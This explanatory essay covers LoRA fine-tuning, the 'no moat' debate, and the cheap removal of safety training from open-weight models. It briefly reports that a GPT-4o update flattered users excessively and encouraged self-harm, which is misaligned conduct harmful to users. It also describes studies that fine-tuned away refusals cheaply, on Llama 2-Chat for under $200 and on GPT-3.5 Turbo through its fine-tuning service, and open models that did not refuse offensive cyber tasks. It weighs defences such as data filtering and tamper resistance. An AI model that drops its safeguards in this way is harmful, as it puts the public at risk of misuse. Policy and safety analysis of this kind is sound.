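Researchers have proposed many changes to LoRA, and Li and colleagues count 71 fine-tuning methods in version 0.21.0 of the PEFT library. DoRA trains the length of each row of a weight matrix separately from its direction. PiSSA starts A and B from the strongest directions of the original matrix, and LoRA+ gives B a higher learning rate than A. Papers introducing such variants often reported large gains, but much of this seems to come from the choice of learning rate. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) found that 46 of 64 earlier papers used a fixed rate, although PiSSA's best rate can be a tenth of LoRA's. With each method tuned separately, plain LoRA and nine variants, including DoRA and PiSSA, peaked within 1–2% of one another. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found, in more than 3,000 experiments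 on 20 variants, that well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most of them. Some differences remain after tuning. Li and colleagues found that DoRA scored higher than LoRA in 10 of 14 comparisons, usually by about a point or less, while LoRA generally caused the least forgetting. After training on code, Llama-3.1-8B's loss on general text rose by 0.043 nats with PiSSA and 0.011 with LoRA. For most users, then, tuning the learning rate is a better use of time than trying different variants.

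### The memo's argument

In the Google memo, Luke Sernau drew a much larger conclusion from cheap fine-tuning. He wrote that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat in AI, meaning a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*, identified him as the author and reported that the memo circulated inside Google in early April 2023. An anonymous person later shared it on a public Discord server, and the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May, a few weeks before QLoRA appeared.

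Sernau argued that almost anyone with an idea could try fine-tuning, because a LoRA update for a model of a popular size cost about $100 and took less than a day. He also claimed that the improvements stack, so one person can teach a model to follow instructions and others can add dialogue, reasoning or tool use without anyone paying for a full training run. A company that retrains a giant model from scratch throws those improvements away. Sernau concluded that fast work on small models would overtake slow work on large ones, and that customers wouldn't pay for a restricted product when a free one was about as good. He advised Google to publish the weights of some small models and let outsiders build on them.

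The pace of that spring made this look plausible. *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) describes the chart behind the memo's claim that the gap was closing. With GPT-4 as the judge and ChatGPT's score set at 100%, LLaMA-13B scored 68%, Alpaca-13B 76% two weeks later, and Vicuna-13B 92% a week after that. Google's own chatbot, Bard, scored 93%. Sernau put Vicuna's training cost at $300, though he called the evaluation method "suspect".

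Vicuna is an awkward example for an argument about LoRA because, as Dettmers and colleagues note, its developers used full fine-tuning, on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. It was cheap to train because the model was modest, the dataset was small, and Meta and OpenAI had already paid to develop their own models. LoRA reduced the hardware such projects needed, but they saved more by not having to pretrain a model.

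Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, called the memo the most interesting thing he had read about them in a while. SemiAnalysis published it with a note that its own analysts disagreed. Roth's *That Google memo about having 'no moat' in AI was real* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accepted that the memo was genuine but said, "I disagree with the conclusions from that." In the full interview, The Verge's *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* (2023), he admitted that he hadn't read the memo in detail, and argued that Google and DeepMind had produced many of the field's breakthroughs over the previous decade and would produce more. This doesn't answer Sernau's point about costs, but Sernau did leave out that the large laboratories would also keep improving.

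### Do cheap updates stack?

Sernau gave a mathematical reason for thinking that small updates could add up to something large. Each one is low-rank, he wrote, but their sum need not be. This is correct, within a limit that He and colleagues state as a standard inequality:

rank(M₁ + M₂) ≤ rank(M₁) + rank(M₂)

The sum of ten rank-16 adapters for the same 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have a rank of up to 160, and reaching the full rank of 4,096 would take at least 256 adapters. Some training methods use this deliberately. ReLoRA, for example, trains an adapter, merges it into the base weights, and repeats with a new one, so that the total change can have a higher rank than any single adapter.

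But rank only counts the directions in which a change can act. A matrix of random numbers almost always has full rank, yet adding one to a model would not improve it. Whether stacking adapters improves a model depends on whether the model retains what it learned from the earlier ones, and the evidence on that is discouraging. In a six-task experiment by Shuttleworth and colleagues, merging one adapter after another caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning.

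Stacking adapters also loses some of the convenience that made LoRA popular. As He and colleagues point out, a user who merges adapters into the base model has to store the whole changed model. Keeping the adapters separate avoids this, but then anyone who wants the latest one must also load every earlier one it builds on.

The bigger problem is that an adapter works only with the base model it was trained on. Sernau counted the loss of earlier improvements as a reason not to retrain from scratch, but developers released new base models anyway. Researchers testing LoRA moved from LLaMA in 2023 to Llama 2 in 2024, and to Llama 3 and Qwen3 in 2025. Cheap fine-tuning was supposed to let improvements accumulate on one model, but it also made it easy to switch to a better one, because users could cheaply retrain their adapters on the same data.

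### Guanaco and "as good as ChatGPT"

Sernau wrote that the best small models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". Dettmers and colleagues made a similar comparison with Guanaco, a chatbot they trained with QLoRA. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B for 24 hours on one GPU, using about 9,000 examples from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. GPT-4 graded Guanaco's and ChatGPT's answers to 80 prompts, and Guanaco's score was 99.3% of ChatGPT's.

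The margin of error was plus or minus 4.4 points. The result also depended on the order in which GPT-4 received the two answers, with 96.7% in one order and 101.9% in the other. ChatGPT here meant GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was no longer OpenAI's best model. GPT-4 scored 114.5% on the same scale.

The comparison with MMLU, the multiple-choice test, is more revealing. Dettmers and colleagues trained LLaMA 65B on several datasets in the same way, and the effects on the two tests were very different:

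| LLaMA 65B, fine-tuned on | Chat score (ChatGPT = 100) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untuned) | not tested | 63.4 |
| Open Assistant (Guanaco) | 99.3 | 62.2 |
| Alpaca | 70.7 | 62.5 |
| FLAN v2 | 48.4 | 63.9 |

The choice of data changed the chat score by a factor of two but the MMLU score by less than two points. By this measure, Guanaco had slightly less knowledge than the untuned model, but it had been trained to present that knowledge the way people expect of a chatbot. Fine-tuning can raise weaker models' MMLU scores. Training on FLAN v2 took LLaMA 7B from 35.1 to 44.5, though FLAN v2's questions resemble those in MMLU. At 65 billion parameters, the gain was only half a point.

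Human judges were at least as generous as GPT-4. On the same 80 prompts, they rated even the 7-billion-parameter Guanaco above ChatGPT, although it answered only 36.6% of MMLU questions correctly and guessing would get 25%. On a larger set of 953 Open Assistant prompts, judged by GPT-4, ChatGPT had an Elo rating of 1015 and the 65-billion-parameter Guanaco had 1008, a gap that means ChatGPT would be expected to win about 51% of comparisons. So Guanaco's answers to ordinary chat prompts were about as well liked as ChatGPT's, but that doesn't show it was equally capable. Dettmers and colleagues warned that chatbot benchmarks of the time were not trustworthy.

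*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style, which raters liked, but gained little ability on tasks the training data didn't cover. That criticism applies most directly to Vicuna. Guanaco's data excluded answers from GPT models, so copying ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation. A few thousand examples of good conversation seem to teach a model how to answer much more easily than they teach it new facts or skills.

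### The forecast in 2026

Sernau predicted that open models "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI's. By mid-2026 they hadn't, at least on the best available measurements. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber skills since 2023, and the most capable models have always been those with private weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that the leading open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

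The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. It also cautions that the estimate covers only cyber skills, and that open models might not repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

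A lag of a few months is small, so Sernau was closer to the truth on that point than a reader in 2023 might have expected. But the open models near the front come from companies that pretrain very large models and release the weights, not from hobbyists stacking $100 updates on small ones. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, describes one of these models, Kimi K3, as having 2.8 trillion parameters. Its Chinese developer acknowledged in July 2026 that it still trailed the strongest closed models overall. Even at 4 bits per weight, a model that size takes up 1.4 TB, enough to fill about thirty 48 GB GPUs. A single gaming card can still fine-tune a small model in an evening, but adapting one near the frontier requires a rack of hardware or a service that rents it out.

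Cheap adaptation still spread. Amazon and Thinking Machines both run adaptation services, and the open-weight models that customers can adapt are cheap to use. AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, counting only tasks that both models always solved. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, and Clark notes that Chinese firms have begun to outcompete Western ones at building and deploying open-weight models.

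American companies have also started to build models for this market. Google now publishes the weights of its small Gemma models, much as Sernau had urged. In July 2026, Thinking Machines released an open-weight model called Inkling for customers to fine-tune on Tinker. In its announcement, which Willison quoted, the company concedes that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed" and recommends it as a base for customization.

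## The debate over cheap removal of safety training

Most developers give a chat model safety training before they release it, which teaches it, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse and ban users. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out those extra protections, so the only protection certain to come with the file is what training has put into the weights, and anyone who has the weights can train them further.

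Safety training is itself a form of fine-tuning. Pretraining has already given the model most of what it knows, and safety training mainly changes how the model responds to requests for the harmful part of that knowledge. Later fine-tuning can reverse this change, probably with little training, as with Guanaco's chat style. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford policy brief, concluded that this kind of fine-tuning removes the guardrails and exposes bad behavior that was already there, rather than adding new bad behavior.

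Lermen and Rogers-Smith (2024) reported in *LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70b*, first released in 2023, that they had cut the model's refusal rate to about 1% for under $200 on one GPU. Meta had invested heavily in the model's safety training, and the low cost of undoing it made LoRA part of the debate over whether companies should publish weights at all.

### What LoRA changes and what it doesn't

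LoRA and QLoRA make fine-tuning cheaper and reduce the hardware it needs, but they don't make anything possible that was impossible before. Without them, someone who could rent a couple of eight-GPU servers could still have used full fine-tuning to train the refusals out of a 70-billion-parameter model.

Most people who want a model without safeguards don't have to train it themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Once a stripped copy is public, the next user pays nothing for the training, whether the first one spent $200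 or $20,000. Cheap fine-tuning therefore mainly affects how soon a stripped copy appears and how many people can make one. For the largest models, that number is still limited, and Tse and colleagues expect the risk to be concentrated among well-resourced groups.

Safety training can also be removed from a model whose weights are private if the company sells fine-tuning as a service. Henderson and colleagues broke down the guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. They concluded that a closed model with such a service carries much the same risk as an open one. That was a fair reading of the evidence in January 2024, but a company selling fine-tuning can inspect customers' training data, test the finished model or close an account, while a company that has published the weights can't. Henderson and colleagues found none of these measures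 foolproof and noted that inspection reduces customers' privacy.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training by accident. In the same research, models fine-tuned on popular, harmless datasets became less likely to refuse harmful requests, though the effect was smaller than with deliberate attempts. Henderson and colleagues imagine a company that customizes a model for a school app and doesn't realize that the model's safety measures are gone. LoRA has made such customization routine, and well-meaning customers have little reason to check whether it has weakened a model's safety training.

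Some models have such weak safeguards against cyber misuse that the price of removing their safety training hardly matters. In July 2026 the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before its developer was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or carry out offensive operations. AISI found much the same with the other open-weight models it tested that year, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks.

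### The case for limiting release

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterward. Casper and colleagues give two OpenAI examples. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released that August, has had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If someone found a serious fault in it, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it and the old copies would still work.

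This means that a company that wrongly withholds a model loses some months of benefit and can release it later, but a company can't undo a wrong release. To use this argument, advocates of restriction don't have to prove that a given model is dangerous, only that nobody can yet rule it out.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous capability more in larger models. This would be expected if safety training teaches models to refuse without removing their dangerous knowledge, because larger models have more of it. A developer who tests only the safety-trained version will therefore underestimate the dangerous capability of a large model by more than that of a small one.

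Open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months. Defenders with access to the best closed systems can use that delay to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. AISI describes the gap as preparation time.

### The case for openness

QLoRA's developers acknowledged that people can abuse fine-tuning. They still expected wide access to do more good than harm, because it allows more independent analysis than leaving the technology to large corporations that don't release models or code for auditing. Some safety research needs the weights, since researchers can't see what happens inside a model through a chat window.

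Cheap fine-tuning is useful in that research too. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to install a defense called circuit breaking. They trained adapters to scramble the model's internal processing of text on dangerous topics while leaving its processing of harmless text unchanged. LoRA can therefore help build safeguards as well as remove them, and it lets a university group test a defense on many models without paying for full fine-tuning each time.

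Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made the most influential argument on this side in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds to what people could already do with closed models, older software or a web search. A model that explains something already on Wikipedia adds little, however alarming the explanation looks. A full analysis has to name the threat, describe the existing risk and defenses, give evidence of added risk, consider how hard it would be to defend against, and state its assumptions. They checked seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. They said an incomplete study may still be right, but can't show by itself that open models make society less safe.

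Kapoor and colleagues' approach does not always support release. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. This misuse is one of the few with many documented victims, and it depends directly on customization, because fine-tuning lets an image generator depict a specific person. The generators run on ordinary laptops and phones, so the researchers saw no realistic way to withdraw them. They recommended acting against people who distribute the images or models tailored to produce such images.

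The US government took up the idea of marginal risk a few months later. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, gathered 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. The accompanying fact sheet from NTIA (2024) recommends that the government watch for risks but "refrain from restricting the availability of open model weights for currently available systems." The monitoring would include how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, and the government would keep the option of restricting access later.

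The report acknowledges a weakness in this plan. Evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after someone has developed or released a model with the dangerous capability. If that model is open-weight, restrictions at that point can affect only later models.

### How much danger does a release add?

Both sides agree that safety training can be removed. They disagree about how much a person gains by removing it, and few developers have measured this. OpenAI did so before releasing gpt-oss, by training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The aim was to estimate the most that an expert attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars could get out of the model. This test is far more demanding than counting refusals, and it assumes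 far more resources than a $200 LoRA run requires.

The resulting model scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's closed reasoning model, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1. In cybersecurity it scored below o3 throughout, and the extra training made hardly any difference. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level, which in biology means a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss as released. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small, and OpenAI published the weights.

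OpenAI was judging its own release, and the study's other weaknesses could bias the results in either direction. The competing open-weight models got no equivalent training, so the comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. But Wallace and colleagues used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and a determined attacker might get further. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the steps that matter, and some had error margins of several points. For biology, o3 was also a lenient yardstick, since OpenAI had just begun to treat a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in that field.

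Wallace and colleagues used the marginal-risk argument to justify a release, but they also warned against relying on marginal risk alone. Because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, many successive models could each add a little risk and pass the test, but together raise it to a level that nobody would have accepted in one step. This seems to be the most serious objection to the marginal-risk argument.

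Open-weight models have since become more capable. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, every model, including o3, failed all the simulated network attacks unless it got hints. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a 32-step simulated attack that AISI had also used to test GLM-5.2. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the attack once. OpenAI used different simulations, so the change since its tests can only be measured roughly. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Their simulation had no active defenders, which makes it easier than most real targets.

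K3 was still well below the most capable American models, which reached step 28.5 on average. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, those models gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none.

How much risk K3 adds therefore depends on what it is compared with. It looks unremarkable beside the best closed models, but UK AISI and CAISI tested those models with their safeguards disabled, and the public versions have them switched on. An attacker choosing between tools would compare K3 with what a monitored service allows, so a weaker model without effective safeguards could add more risk than one would infer from the scores. Nobody has yet measured this directly.

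### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

If fine-tuning exposes knowledge that a model gained in pretraining, one remedy is to filter that knowledge out of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had filtered texts about dual-use biology. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords. In the milder version, a small classifier then rechecked some of those documents and restored the ones it classified as harmless. The strictest version removed 8 to 9% of all documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

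The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and performed as well as the unfiltered models on other topics. They also resisted learning the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what defenses added after pretraining could withstand. An attacker has to teach such a model the subject, which is much harder than removing its refusals.

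But a filtered model can still use what it reads. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the model's input, as a search tool would, the model answered the questions. Circuit breaking helped against this, but neither it nor any combination of defenses they tried held up when an attacker also retrained the model. No one knows how much the missing knowledge would handicap a large model with a search engine. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of models, but they knew of no direct test.

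OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous biology from the pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model trained without that halving. Casper and colleagues take the two results to mean that success depends on the details of the filtering, which companies seldom publish. Filtering seems to work best when it covers a whole area of science. It does little to reduce general tendencies such as toxicity, and it may be a poor fit for cybersecurity, where defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. The models O'Brien and colleagues trained were also small. The unfiltered one scored only about 50% on the multiple-choice biology test, where guessing gets 25%, so their results don't show that filtering works on a model that knows enough biology to be dangerous.

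### Making safeguards harder to remove

Another approach, tamper-resistant training, tries to make the safeguards in a finished model hard to remove with further training. Developers of these methods often report that the safeguards withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more. Casper and colleagues write that when other researchers attack the methods, the best fail after several hundred fine-tuning steps, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

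Cheap fine-tuning makes this standard hard to meet. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defense that multiplies the attacker's work by a hundred is impressive as research, but it is a modest obstacle if the attack originally cost a few cents. A defense would have to make the attack difficult in some other way, perhaps by requiring training data that is hard to get, and it is unclear whether that would stop many people.

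Casper and colleagues list these among 16 open problems, along with others about testing. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported trying to retrain it for harm before release. There is no standard way to run such a test, and a safeguard that survives one kind of tampering often fails against another. Casper and colleagues also ask how to trace modified copies once they spread, since users can switch off many of the watermarks that would identify them.

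Developers can also release a model gradually. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, co-authored the framework by Tse and colleagues. It let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A gradual release gives a company time to reconsider publishing the weights, but it has no effect on what people do with them afterwards.

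### How EU law treats people who modify models

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to take steps such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. A person who fine-tunes someone else's model might become a provider too. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a person who modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

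A typical LoRA run comes nowhere near this. LoRA does about two thirds of the arithmetic of full training for each token. If the original model trained on T tokens and the LoRA run uses t, the run passes the threshold only when

(2/3) × t > (1/3) × T, or t > T/2

To reach the threshold, a fine-tuning run would have to process half as many tokens as pretraining did. For Llama 2, which trained on about 2 trillion tokens, that would be 1 trillion. One pass through a question-and-answer dataset of 100 million tokens is a ten-thousandth of that. The gap in GPU time is also large. Kapoor and colleagues cite 3.3 million GPU-hours for training the whole Llama 2 series, while QLoRA's developers trained the largest Guanaco in 24 GPU-hours, starting from an earlier model similar in size to the largest Llama 2.

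Because the rule's threshold is based on computing power, a small firm that adapts a model to its own documents avoids the paperwork meant for the model's developer. Someone who uses LoRA to remove safety training is also exempt, because that takes no more computation. Other laws still apply to what that person does with the model.
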